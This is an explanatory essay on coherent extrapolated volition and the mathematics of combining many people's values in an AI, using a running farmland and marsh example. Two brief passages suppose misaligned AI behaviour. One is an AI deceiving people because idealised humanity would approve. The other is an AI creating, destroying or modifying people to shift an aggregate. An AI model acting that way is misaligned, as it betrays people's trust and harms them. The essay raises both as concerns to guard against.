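A majority that can rewrite the rules could use that power against everyone else. Yudkowsky considers the case where 80% of people would still be selfish after extrapolation. They might let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, or exclude the other 20% from the procedure. He accepts that this "is a real possibility". The rule that let a determined 10% block an indifferent 60% can't be relied on to prevent this, because it is one of the rules he removed from the foundations.

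He also refuses to write a bill of rights into the initial procedure. Given ten rights to choose, he says, he would get at least three wrong, and mistakes at that level would be hard to undo. He guesses that the first replacement procedure would contain a bill of rights anyway. His safeguard is a "Last Judge", someone who looks at the predicted outcome before the AI acts on it and can answer only yes or no. (He later sketched a further veto for the people who contributed to the project.)

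*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues for the fixed rules that Yudkowsky rejects. If an AI running CEV concluded that idealised humanity would approve of some well-meant deception, it would deceive people. The paper proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that would bind an AI whatever people would want on reflection, because achieving nearly any set of goals requires them. The case is strongest for accuracy and competence, since an AI can't work out what people would want if they knew more unless it knows more itself. The case is weaker for honesty, which the paper concedes not every goal requires. A fixed rule of honesty is therefore a moral choice by the developers, and Yudkowsky's worry about getting three in ten rules wrong applies to it.

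Strength of feeling still counts in Yudkowsky's later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. He expects that a small group strongly opposed to hurting animals would get its way, since most people would gain little from hurting them. The mechanism he has in mind is closer to a parliament in which delegates bargain. He also says that nobody should try CEV with the first powerful AI they build. That AI should do some limited task that gets humanity out of immediate danger, and people could agree now to use CEV for the second.

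### Will people's wishes cohere?

Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect people to agree more after extrapolation than they do today. Some disputes rest on mistakes of fact, which more knowledge would remove. Others come from poor reasoning, or from impulses that people would rather not have. He also argues that hatred tends to cancel out while love adds up. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis pull in opposite directions, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, pull in the same direction.

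The argument that hatreds cancel out works when two groups of similar size hate each other. If many groups all despise the same small minority, their hatreds add up, just as love does. The minority's resistance might still be strong and clear enough to block them, as in the 60% and 10% case, but that depends on the weighting rule, not on the hatreds cancelling out.

Extrapolation could also make people's values diverge. In *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, Stuart Armstrong suggests that humans are fairly alike in everyday decisions but much less so in large-scale ones. Whether someone is a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist or an extreme libertarian is a very poor guide to whether they are polite or kind, but a far better guide to how they would reshape the world, which a superintelligence could do. Much of the apparent agreement may exist only because nobody has ever had to act on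 their ideology in full.

Yudkowsky hopes that people who disagree about values can at least agree on a procedure. On Arbital he compares them to two physicists whose estimates of the electron's mass differ by a factor of a million. Neither would accept an AI programmed with the other's estimate, and both would hate a compromise halfway between the two, but they can agree to have the AI find the answer from the evidence. In the 2004 essay he imagines cautious al-Qaeda programmers asking what advice they would give an atheist building a superintelligence. They couldn't persuade an atheist to implement the Qur'an, so they would advise him to extrapolate his own values and include the whole world in the extrapolation.

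*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects to the story's ending, in which the fundamentalists and the atheist discover a single shared volition. It argues that people have no such volition to discover, because moralities are full of details particular to each culture and have no shared human core.

In the story, the two sides agree on a procedure but leave open whether they would agree on its result. Their agreement is fragile. Yudkowsky's terrorists accept the procedure partly because they expect everyone to accept Islam after enough extrapolation. The atheist presumably expects a different result, so at least one of them is wrong. Yudkowsky admits on Arbital that a procedure is easier to agree on before it has produced an answer, or if the AI never reveals the answer. The physicists are also in a better position than the programmers,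 because the electron's mass doesn't depend on what the physicists believe.

### What the AI does when they don't

Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that the AI should leave a matter alone if people's wishes about it fail to cohere. It should stop a rogue AI from turning everyone into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want it to, but it shouldn't interfere with their pizza toppings. The 2004 essay similarly describes an AI that gives civilisation "emergency first aid" and leaves the rest to people. Where humanity's choices are still unpredictable, the AI keeps options open.

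This works well for pizza because each person can have a different topping, but Ana and Chloe can't each have their own region. A commenter on the Arbital page notes that many people have preferences about the world, not only about their own lives, and that satisfying those preferences uses resources that others want for something else. If the AI leaves the region alone, whoever owns the tractors will decide what happens to it.

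Yudkowsky suggests a rule for cases where the AI must choose. If two people want juice and the AI can bring only one kind, it should bring one they both like. If there isn't one, it should find a kind that one likes and the other doesn't mind, and "flip a coin or something" to decide who wins. That resembles the mixed plan, which nobody ranks last. The rule is sensible in this case, but it differs from weighing share, strength and clarity, and could give a different answer.

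Wishes might also fail to cohere about anything, which Yudkowsky in 2004 treated as a possible discovery that there is nothing humanity can be said to want. An AI that found extrapolation too chaotic would have to stop and call a programmer or shut itself down safely, and it must never force an answer. He would let it try a few variations, such as extrapolating a little further or doing the steps in a different order. He would also give the programmers about three attempts at a starting procedure, but he thought anyone who tried sixteen in search of a good one would be incompetent.

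On Arbital, Yudkowsky is more inclined to blame the definition. If the AI reports that people don't coherently want to avoid being eaten by a paperclip maximiser, its programmers have probably defined "want" in a silly way and should think again. This is reasonable in an extreme case, since it is hard to believe there is no way at all to help a large group of people. But if programmers treat every incoherent result as a sign of a bad definition, they can never learn that people's values really conflict. Yudkowsky sees a related danger in trying a dozen definitions until one passes, because that one would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

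Some researchers prefer not to depend on convergence. *Positive Alignment* (2026) drops the assumption that human flourishing leads to a coherent endpoint and aims to support many people and organisations pursuing different goals.

### Incoherence within one person

So far each person has had consistent wishes, but real people often don't. Yudkowsky's example on Arbital is someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. This is Condorcet's cycle within one person's preferences, and experiments in behavioural economics have produced similar cycles. No utility function fits these preferences, but an AI could still help the person. It could offer all three toppings at once and see which one they pick, or work out which they would enjoy most. It could explain the cycle and ask again. It could also let them choose for themselves and only make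 sure the pizza isn't poisonous. These methods may lead to different pizzas, but any of them is better than refusing to help.

In *Superintelligence odds and ends I* (2014), the mathematician Olle Häggström suggests that human values might be incoherent in a way that nobody can fix without giving up something central to them. Nearly everyone would reject a future in which people lie in bed with electrodes stimulating their pleasure centres, because they would have nothing to strive for. Suppose people instead choose a future F1 that lacks something worth striving for. Let F2 be the same except that they have it. F2 must be better, or the missing thing wouldn't have been worth striving for. If F2 also lacks something worth striving for, then F3 is better again, and so on. The series may end with the beds and electrodes, in which case a superintelligence could offer no future that satisfies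 people's values.

A commenter replied that people may value the whole sequence of finding a goal, struggling with it, achieving it and looking back. On that view, F2 isn't better if somebody simply hands people what they were working towards in F1. This seems a good answer to the example, though the commenter admitted that a more complicated theory of the good life would be harder to build into an AI. Häggström wasn't sure how serious the example was, and his more general worry doesn't depend on it.

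CEV might still work despite that kind of incoherence if the AI did as little as Yudkowsky suggests. The AI can cure a disease without determining whether F3 is better than F2. The incoherence would be a much worse problem for an AI that had to find the best possible future and build it.

### Goertzel's alternatives

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wanted to keep the search for a coherent set of shared values without extrapolating anyone's values. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), he rewrites the story of Fred and Steve as one about marriage. Fred wants to marry Susie and says this is because she is smart and sexy. The AI discovers that she reminds him of his mother, predicts that he would be disgusted if that attraction faded, and concludes that he doesn't really want to marry her. Goertzel would be extremely wary of any being that treated him this way. He uses "volition" to mean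 roughly what a person actually chooses, so in his sense Fred's volition is to marry Susie and, in the original story, to kill Steve.

Yudkowsky shares some of this unease in the case of humans. He writes that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept that. He thinks the precautions should be different for an AI, because carrying out a foolish wish with enormous power can be as bad as murder.

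Goertzel's method starts with what people want and believe now. He puts a person's goals and beliefs together in one set, because goals often depend on beliefs, as Ben's wish to drain the marsh might depend on thinking that the soil is rich. The AI then searches for a single set that does well on four criteria:

- it is logically consistent
- it is compact, meaning that it has a short description
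- it is similar, on average, to the sets that people actually hold
- the evidence supports its beliefs.

False beliefs count against a set, but they don't rule it out, because Goertzel thinks even a superintelligence might struggle to predict how people would react to losing them.

The method leaves many settings open, including how to take the average, and a simplified version of the region shows how much that can matter. Suppose the only issue is what fraction of the land should be wild. Ana and Ben say 0, Chloe says 1, and the AI picks the fraction with the smallest average distance from their answers. It picks 0, all farmland, if it averages the plain distances, but one-third if it squares them first. Raising the distances to higher powers moves the answer toward one-half. Goertzel lists the choice of power among the free settings, which he calls "a feature not a bug" because people can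 argue about them openly. He suspects that CEV would have just as many if anyone wrote it down precisely.

Goertzel also has some experimental evidence against step-by-step extrapolation. He used a probabilistic reasoning program to repair inconsistent sets of beliefs by replacing one belief at a time. Sometimes the program ended up with a set very different from the original, even when a consistent set was close by. Goertzel acknowledges that this isn't the same as extrapolating a person. But it shows that a series of reasonable improvements can lead unnecessarily far from the starting point, which Yudkowsky's measure of distance is supposed to guard against.

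Another objection is that growing out of one's own illusions is part of being human. If an AI arranges the world around the person Fred will eventually become, it takes away his chance to realise for himself that he doesn't love Susie in the right way. Under Goertzel's method, the AI's goals would change as people changed. He accepts that the AI would also inherit more of people's bad qualities. He suggests counting only the goals and beliefs that people show in a reflective frame of mind, which would exclude anyone in a rage. This restriction brings back a little idealisation and requires somebody to decide who is calm enough to count.

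Readers tended to mistake aggregation for averaging, so in 2012 Goertzel proposed coherent *blended* volition instead. According to LessWrong's entry on the idea, a blend combines the most important parts of several views into something new, and people do the blending themselves through discussion, perhaps with the help of the internet. For the region, they might find a way to farm that leaves the marsh intact, instead of dividing the land between farmland and wilderness.

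Everyone whose views go into the blend has to agree that it contains enough of their own. This protects minorities better than any weighting of strength and clarity, because nobody can be outweighed. But Chloe could then reject every blend with less wilderness than she wants, and each of several billion other people could reject blends that don't contain enough of what they want.

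## Adding up weighted utilities

Yudkowsky didn't give a formula for combining people's wishes. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under three conditions, only one kind of formula is possible. The group's utility for an outcome *x* must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities:

*G*(*x*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*x*) + …

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the conditions like this:

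- Each person ranks gambles by expected utility.
- The group, or the AI acting for it, does the same.
- If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, the group does too. If someone also finds it better, the group prefers it. (This is a strong form of the Pareto condition.)

The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the odds of every gamble, and that the people and their preferences are fixed. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post applying the result to AI, warns that if the AI counted whoever existed at the time instead of a fixed population, people would have a reason to create, destroy or modify others to change the total in their favour, and the AI might too.

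### Why the utilities add up

Most proofs of the theorem use algebra that hides the reason for it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, need little more than a coin toss. Suppose Ana and Chloe each get a piece of fruit. Both like bananas best and coconuts least, so set each woman's utility at 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Set the group's utility at 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts. Now compare two lotteries:

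| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Ana gets an apple, Chloe a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Apart | Ana gets an apple, Chloe a coconut | Ana gets a coconut, Chloe a strawberry |

Ana has an even chance of an apple in both lotteries, and Chloe has an even chance of a strawberry. Neither cares which lottery they play, so by the Pareto condition the group mustn't care either. The two lotteries therefore have the same expected utility for the group:

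½ *G*(apple, strawberry) + ½ · 0 = ½ *G*(apple, coconut) + ½ *G*(coconut, strawberry)

If we double both sides, the value of pleasing both women equals the value of pleasing Ana alone plus the value of pleasing Chloe alone.

If Chloe gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ana has anything at stake, so the group has to rank gambles over Ana's fruit as she does. The group's utility in these cases is therefore Ana's utility times a constant, and that constant is her weight. Chloe's weight is defined the same way, using cases where Ana's fruit is fixed.

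This proof assumes that any fruit for Ana can be paired with any fruit for Chloe. Other proofs don't need that assumption, but without it, more than one set of weights may fit. In the region, for example, Ana and Ben have identical utilities, so only their combined weight matters. Giving each a weight of 1 leads to the same choices as giving Ana 2 and Ben 0.

People who value equality will object to the coin toss. The "together" lottery always treats the women alike, while the "apart" lottery always gives only one of them a coconut. Greaves notes that anyone who thinks equality is valuable in itself has a principled reason to reject the Pareto condition for gambles.

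The LessWrong post replies that an AI that doesn't maximise a weighted sum may make a choice that is worse for everyone. Suppose the mixed plan is unavailable and the AI can either toss a coin between farmland and wilderness or divide the region into small plots, which all three residents rate at 3. The coin toss has an expected utility of 5 for Ana and Ben and 15 for Chloe, so all three prefer it. But an AI that cares only about the worst-off person in each final outcome will choose the plots, because the coin toss is certain to leave somebody with 0. If every resident knows the odds and wants to take the chance, the AI doesn't seem to be refusing on anyone's behalf.

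*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if a group violates the Pareto condition only slightly, its utility function is still close to a weighted sum.

### The weights decide the outcome

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. If Ana and Ben each have a weight of 1 and Chloe has a weight of *w*, farmland (P) scores 20, the mixed plan (Q) scores 16 + 10*w*, and wilderness (R) scores 30*w*.

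| Chloe's weight | P: all farmland | Q: mixed | R: all wilderness | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 18 | 6 | P |
| 0.6 | 20 | 22 | 18 | Q |
| 1 | 20 | 26 | 30 | R |

Farmland wins if Chloe's weight is below 0.4, the mixed plan wins between 0.4 and 0.8, and wilderness wins above 0.8. All three choices are consistent with the theorem.

Giving everyone a weight of 1 favours wilderness only because Chloe's numbers run up to 30, so it isn't as neutral as it looks. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that the theorem can't guarantee people equal weight unless the sizes of their utility numbers mean something. Someone has to supply the common scale and justify the particular weights.

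The weights correspond to points on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of options where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. On a graph with Ana's utility (which is also Ben's) on the horizontal axis and Chloe's on the vertical, P is at (10, 0), Q at (8, 10) and R at (0, 30). If the AI can also choose between plans at random, it can reach the points on the straight lines between them. For instance, an even lottery between P and Q is at (9, 5). The frontier runs from P to Q to R.

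The weights determine how much one person's gain counts against another's loss along this line. Moving from P to Q, Ana and Ben lose 2 points each and Chloe gains 10, so the move is worthwhile if each of her points counts for more than 0.4 of one of theirs. Moving from Q to R, they lose 8 points each and she gains 20, so her points must count for more than 0.8 of theirs.

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), the mathematician Andrew Critch proves that if an AI serves two people and can randomise, its policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. Pareto optimality is a modest standard, since a policy that serves one person and ignores the other meets it. Critch remarks that two nations would hardly agree to such a policy.

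Weights can't single out every point on the frontier. When Chloe's weight is exactly 0.4, P, Q and every lottery between them score 20. The AI is indifferent among them, so no weight will make it prefer the even lottery to both P and Q.

An agent that maximises expected utility never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results, even though a lottery is sometimes the obvious compromise. A commenter on the LessWrong post imagines one agent who only wants 90% of the universe turned into paperclips and another who only wants 90% turned into staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. An AI that tossed a coin would give each a 50% chance, whereas one that chose paperclips or staples outright would leave the other agent worse off than if it had fought.

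One proposal is to toss the coin first and then build an AI for the winner. The commenter accepted that this works technically but found it unsatisfying, because the finished AI wouldn't reflect the agents' joint preferences. Critch suggested changing the utilities very slightly so that the frontier curves, which would let the weights pick out a particular point.

### Is the total a measure of welfare?

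Harsanyi thought his theorem provided a foundation for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. Amartya Sen disagreed, because the theorem's utilities represent choices between gambles, which may depend on people's caution as well as their welfare. Ana's indifference between the mixed plan and an 80% chance of farmland might mean that the mixed plan gives her 80% of the welfare that farmland would, counting wilderness as zero. But she would make the same choices if she were cautious and her utility were the square root of her welfare, in which case the mixed plan would give her only 64% of farmland's welfare, since √0.64 = 0.8.

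The difference affects how an AI would distribute welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare an outcome in which two people have 5 units of welfare each with one in which one person has 10 and the other has none. Total welfare is the same in both. But if utility is the square root of welfare, total utility is about 4.5 in the equal outcome and 3.2 in the unequal one. Adding utilities then gives priority to the worse off, as a rival theory to utilitarianism does.

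The economist John Weymark added that even the plain sum depends on how the utilities are written as numbers. None of the utilities in the region is negative, so squaring them would leave everyone's ranking of the outcomes unchanged. To make the same choices, the group would then have to add up weighted square roots of the squared numbers.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, defend a connection between Harsanyi's theorem and welfare. They imagine an observer who ranks riskless outcomes by adding up people's welfare, as the classical utilitarians did. They assume that this ranking can be extended to gambles without breaking any of Harsanyi's conditions. Given some technical assumptions, they prove that the observer's welfare numbers must be the same utilities that represent people's choices between gambles. Any other observer who meets the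 conditions must then use a weighted sum of those numbers.

A utilitarian could reject the assumption about gambles. If people are cautious, maximising expected total welfare will sometimes mean imposing a gamble that everyone would rather avoid, and a committed utilitarian might accept that.

Greaves instead replies that the whole dispute is "a semantic storm in a teacup". She argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" probably had no definite scale, so Harsanyi didn't confuse utility with some other quantity. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the idea with boxes in a warehouse. Anyone can see which box fits through the door, but "twice the size" could mean twice the length, the volume or the area of a face. Choices between gambles provide one natural scale for welfare, but there are others, such as how many years in one state of health are as good as a year in a better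 one.

Sen's objection limits what an AI's designers can claim more than it undermines the formula. An AI that maximises a weighted sum with positive weights won't go against a unanimous preference, whatever the utilities measure. But the designers can't tell Chloe that the AI maximises the residents' total welfare without an argument like Greaves's. Even Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism, because people might not all count equally.

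### When people disagree about the facts

So far the residents have agreed on the odds. Now suppose they disagree about what will happen if they open an old sluice gate on the river. Ana and Ben are 90% sure it will drain the marsh and turn the whole region into farmland. Chloe is 90% sure it will flood the fields and return the whole region to wilderness. They all agree that one or the other will happen.

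By their own estimates, opening the gate is worth 9 each to Ana and Ben and 27 to Chloe. The mixed plan is worth 8 each to Ana and Ben and 10 to Chloe, so all three want to open the gate. But no single estimate of the chance of farmland could justify that choice for all three, because Ana and Ben should open the gate only if the chance is above 80%, and Chloe only if it is below two-thirds. If the chance is actually 75%, opening the gate is worth 7.5 to each of them, and they would all be better off with the mixed plan.

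The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this *spurious unanimity*, where people agree on what to do for incompatible reasons. The men who both want a duel because each expects to win are another case. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) describes a poor country where everyone wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect it to end a way of life they consider backward. The others love that way of life and expect the bridge not to affect it. Mongin argues that their agreement gives an outside funder no reason to build the bridge, because they want it for opposite reasons.

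Spurious unanimity also makes it impossible to extend Harsanyi's theorem in the obvious way, by combining everyone's beliefs into one set of probabilities and everyone's values into one utility function. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) assume that the group's beliefs depend only on individual beliefs and its values only on individual values. They also require the group to respect unanimous beliefs and never choose an option when everyone prefers another. Only a dictatorial rule for combining beliefs, under which the group adopts one person's probabilities, meets all these requirements.

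For example, under plan A the region becomes farmland if next spring is dry and wilderness if it is wet, and plan B does the reverse. Ana wants farmland and expects a dry spring, while Chloe wants wilderness and expects a wet one, so both prefer plan A. If the AI compromises between their forecasts by treating dry and wet springs as equally likely, it will be indifferent between the plans whatever weights it uses, because each plan gives an even chance of farmland or wilderness. Yet the Pareto condition requires it to prefer plan A.

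The AI could satisfy the condition here by leaning towards Ana's forecast and also ranking farmland above wilderness. But Ana and Chloe can disagree about other events too. In a theorem from 1995, Mongin showed that if everyone, including the group, follows the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty, the ordinary Pareto condition makes one person a dictator over the group's beliefs or its values. Under a stronger version of the condition, no rule works at all. (Both results require that people's beliefs and values differ enough.)

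*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers people who each hold a range of probabilities instead of a single estimate. One form of the Pareto condition still conflicts with respecting everyone's tastes, even if they all hold the same range.

A natural remedy is to ignore spurious unanimity. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler require the group to respect unanimous preferences only when people agree on the relevant probabilities. This removes the impossibility, and the group's utilities and probabilities are then both weighted averages of the individuals', up to the scale of the utilities. An AI following this rule could refuse to open the sluice gate.

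Even averaging beliefs can go wrong. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, without seeing the other's. Both then say that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Each would say this only after drawing a white ball, so an observer should conclude that two were drawn and the total is even. Averaging their probabilities would give the wrong answer because it ignores the evidence behind them.

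An AI might avoid averaging by working out the facts for itself. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests applying the Pareto condition to what people would want if they knew the probabilities as well as the AI does. This fits well with CEV, which is already based on what people would want if they knew more. If the AI puts the chance of farmland at 75%, all three residents would want the mixed plan on that estimate, and the AI can leave the gate shut. But another commenter doubts that an "accurate" probability means much outside simple cases like dice. People can also see the same evidence and disagree because they started from different assumptions, and the AI would have to choose whose assumptions to use.

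### Weights that follow predictions

Critch keeps the Pareto condition and lets people judge a policy by their own beliefs. He considers two people who agree on a policy for a jointly owned machine before it sees anything. They know each other's beliefs and still disagree. He proves that, if the policy is Pareto-optimal, the machine must judge how well an action serves each person by that person's own beliefs. It must also multiply each person's weight by the probability they gave to what the machine has since observed:

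new weight ∝ old weight × probability given to the observation

Suppose two people start with weights of 0.5 each, and the machine observes something that one of them gave a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Their weights become 0.45 and 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1. If the probabilities are reversed for the next observation, the weights become equal again.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. Neither cares about the colour, but they can bet on it. If Alice gets the whole cake when it looks red and Bob gets it when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from splitting it equally.

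A robot with fixed weights can't offer them this bet. It always splits the cake if Alice's weight is between one-third and two-thirds, gives her all of it if her weight is higher, and gives Bob all of it if her weight is lower. At the two borderline weights it can vary its choice, but either Alice or Bob still expects no more than 20. If the weights instead start equal and then shift according to how well each person predicted the cake's color, Alice's weight becomes 0.9 when the cake is red. Giving her the whole cake then scores 27 and splitting it scores 20, so the robot gives her all of it.

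The proof treats the two people as two possible states of the world, as if a hidden coin toss had decided whose beliefs and values are correct. A Pareto-optimal policy is the best policy for a single agent who doesn't know how the coin landed. As that agent learns more, it uses Bayes' rule to update the odds of heads and tails, and those odds are the weights. If both people always assign the same probability to what the machine sees, the ratio of their weights doesn't change, and the result is Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights.

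### Should better forecasters get more say?

The case for shifting the weights is that everybody agrees to it in advance, because Alice and Bob each expect less cake if they turn down the bet. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), a later version of the work, adds a political reason. If two nations can't agree on what a shared AI should do, they may race to build separate ones and neglect safety. A policy that looks better to both sides makes sharing more attractive.

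But Alice and Bob can't both be right about the cake. If it is equally likely to look red or green, the bet is worth only 15 to each of them, and both would have done better by sharing. Their agreement to bet is a case of spurious unanimity, which counts under Critch's theorem but which Mongin would have the group disregard.

The loser also gives up more than a cake when the AI controls everything. Suppose all three residents start with a weight of 1, so the AI favours wilderness. They agree about what each plan would do, but Ana and Ben give a dry spring a probability of 0.9 and Chloe gives it 0.1. If the spring is dry, Chloe's weight falls to one-ninth of each of theirs, well below 0.4. The AI then turns the region into farmland because Chloe was wrong about the rain.

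If she makes three independent mistakes of that size, each of the others has 729 times her weight. If she assigned zero probability to an event that then happens, her weight drops to zero permanently. A resident who never learned to read a weather map has as much at stake in the marsh as one who did, so it seems unfair to let forecasting skill decide how much she counts. The bet is easier to defend between companies that have good advisers and can afford to lose.

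Designers could reduce the problem by helping people share what they know before the weights start to change. Critch recognises that his assumption that people will keep disagreeing is unrealistic if Alice knows that Bob has seen evidence she hasn't. She might accept a lower weight in exchange for his information. Critch also leaves open how to stop people lying about their beliefs and values, and how to ensure each person does better than they would without an agreement. Critch and Russell add that people must remain willing to honour the contract after losing their bets.

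Weights may also have to change when people agree about the facts but differ in patience. Suppose Ana values each year 10% less than the year before, while Chloe values all years equally. If they start with equal weights, a benefit to Ana ten years from now counts 35% as much as the same benefit to Chloe. An AI that reset their weights to be equal every year would keep abandoning its earlier plans. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) concludes that a consistent AI needs rewards that depend on the past as well as the present.

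Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, studies groups that maximise expected utility and learn by Bayes' rule, as a single rational person would. Given continuity and a minimal unanimity condition, he proves that such a group must add up its members' values but combine their beliefs with a geometric average, which multiplies them instead of adding them. For the sluice gate, Ana and Ben each put the odds of farmland at 9 to 1 in favour, and Chloe puts them at 1 to 9. With equal weight on each forecast, the AI multiplies the three odds and takes the cube root, which gives about a 68% chance of farmland. On that estimate, opening the gate is worth 6.8 to Ana and Ben and 9.7 to Chloe, less than the mixed plan is worth to each of them. The AI therefore leaves the gate shut although everyone wants it open, whereas Critch's AI would open it.

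## Putting people's values on a common scale

Equal weights mean little when each person's units are arbitrary. If Ana scores farmland, the mixed plan and wilderness as 100, 80 and 0 instead of 10, 8 and 0, her own choices stay the same. But the totals for the three options change from 20, 26 and 30 to 110, 98 and 30, so the AI chooses farmland instead of wilderness.

Putting people's values on a common scale is known as the problem of interpersonal comparison of utility. Harsanyi's theorem implies that a group should add its members' utilities, but it doesn't solve this problem. Kenneth Arrow complained, "I have no objection to adding them up if there's something to add" (quoted in Caradonna and Raines, *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, 2026). Researchers who train language models face the same difficulty. For example, *The Sign Estimator* (2025) takes the sum of users' utilities as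 the target for training on people's comparisons, which assumes that one user's unit of utility is worth as much as another's.

### Dividing by range or spread

The usual remedy is normalisation, which rescales everyone's numbers so that some feature of them is the same for each person. Range normalisation puts each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1:

*u′*(*x*) = (*u*(*x*) − worst) / (best − worst)

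Ana's and Ben's rows each become 1, 0.8, 0, and Chloe's becomes 0, 0.33, 1. The totals are 2 for farmland, 1.93 for the mixed plan and 1 for wilderness, so farmland wins narrowly.

Variance normalisation uses the whole row instead of its two ends. It subtracts the person's average and divides by the standard deviation σ:

*u′*(*x*) = (*u*(*x*) − mean) / σ, where σ² is the average of (*u*(*x*) − mean)²

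Ana's mean is 6 and her σ is 4.3. Chloe's are 13.3 and 12.5.

Only the division affects the AI's choice, because subtracting a constant from someone's row lowers every option's score by the same amount. Each method therefore gives Chloe a weight equal to Ana's divisor divided by Chloe's. The AI picks farmland if this weight is below 0.4 and the mixed plan if it is between 0.4 and 0.8.

| Divide by | Ana and Ben | Chloe | Chloe's weight | Choice |
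|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (raw numbers) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Wilderness |
| Range | 10 | 30 | 0.33 | Farmland |
| Standard deviation | 4.3 | 12.5 | 0.35 | Farmland |
| Average gap between two options | 6.7 | 20 | 0.33 | Farmland |
| Best minus mean | 4 | 16.7 | 0.24 | Farmland |
| Mean minus worst | 6 | 13.3 | 0.45 | Mixed plan |

Amartya Sen suggested a rule equivalent to the last row to show that there is no special reason to consider the range fair, and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli made the same point with the row above it. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, reject both rules because they treat mirror images differently. Suppose one person finds most options good and a few terrible, and another has the same scale turned upside down, so that most options are bad and a few are wonderful. Each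 rule gives one of them more influence than the other.

### Exaggeration

Suppose the residents report their own numbers and the AI adds them up unadjusted. If Ana doubles hers, the totals become 30, 34 and 30, so the mixed plan wins instead of wilderness, a better result for Ana. Ben and Chloe can inflate their numbers too, and the outcome soon depends on who is willing to report the largest ones.

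Normalisation makes it pointless for people to double their scores, since 20, 16, 0 and 10, 8, 0 rescale to the same values. But people can still lie about the spacing between their scores. Under range normalisation, Chloe could claim that the mixed plan is halfway up her scale instead of a third of the way. This raises the plan's total to 2.1, so it beats farmland, her worst outcome. The same lie works under variance normalisation. If Ana and Ben expect Chloe to lie, they can each lower their score for the mixed plan from 0.8 to 0.7, and farmland wins again.

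Stuart Armstrong worked on these methods with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he states that every normalisation that respects the Pareto condition and has no dictator sometimes rewards people for lying about their values. Cotton-Barratt showed that variance normalisation resists lying in certain cases where the liar doesn't know what the others want, though Armstrong admitted that he hadn't fully understood the result. An AI that worked out people's values for itself, as in CEV, wouldn't have to trust their reports, but it would still need to put those values on a common scale.

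### The case for variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues developed their argument mainly for one person who is unsure which moral theory is true. She wants to choose the option with the highest expected value across the theories, but each theory has its own arbitrary unit of value. They propose a principle of *equal say*, under which theories she finds equally probable should have equal influence on what she does.

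Range normalisation can violate this badly. Sophie is 99% confident in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives 1% to a theory that classes every act as either permissible or forbidden, and forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family with a lie. With both ranges equal, the lie is as bad for the second theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is for the first. Sophie must not lie, even if her confidence in the second theory were only 0.000001%. A theory that puts every act at one end of its scale or the other has high stakes in almost every decision, while the utilitarian theory has high stakes only in extraordinary ones. Dividing by the standard deviation partly corrects this, because a theory with all its values at the two ends has a large standard deviation for its range.

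They also give two formal arguments. In the first, every theory starts out indifferent between all options and can move the same distance away from indifference. Ana's row is the point (10, 8, 0), and the nearest indifferent point is (6, 6, 6). The straight-line distance between them is √56, or about 7.5. For Chloe it is 21.6. These distances are proportional to the standard deviations, so giving every theory the same distance equalises variance. Other measures of distance lead to different methods. Using the largest change to any one option's score leads to range normalisation, and using the sum of the changes leads to equalising the average distance from the median.

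The second argument draws on the theory of voting power. Suppose Sophie becomes very slightly more confident in one theory, and nothing is known about what the others recommend. The chance that this reverses her choice between two options is proportional to the gap between the values the theory assigns them. The gain from the reversal, measured by that theory, is proportional to the same gap. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the square of the gap. The average squared gap is proportional to the variance, so the argument supports equalising variance across theories. If one counts only the chance of a reversal, the argument supports equalising the average gap instead. The authors prefer variance because it is the only method that both arguments support, and because they find those versions of the arguments the most natural.

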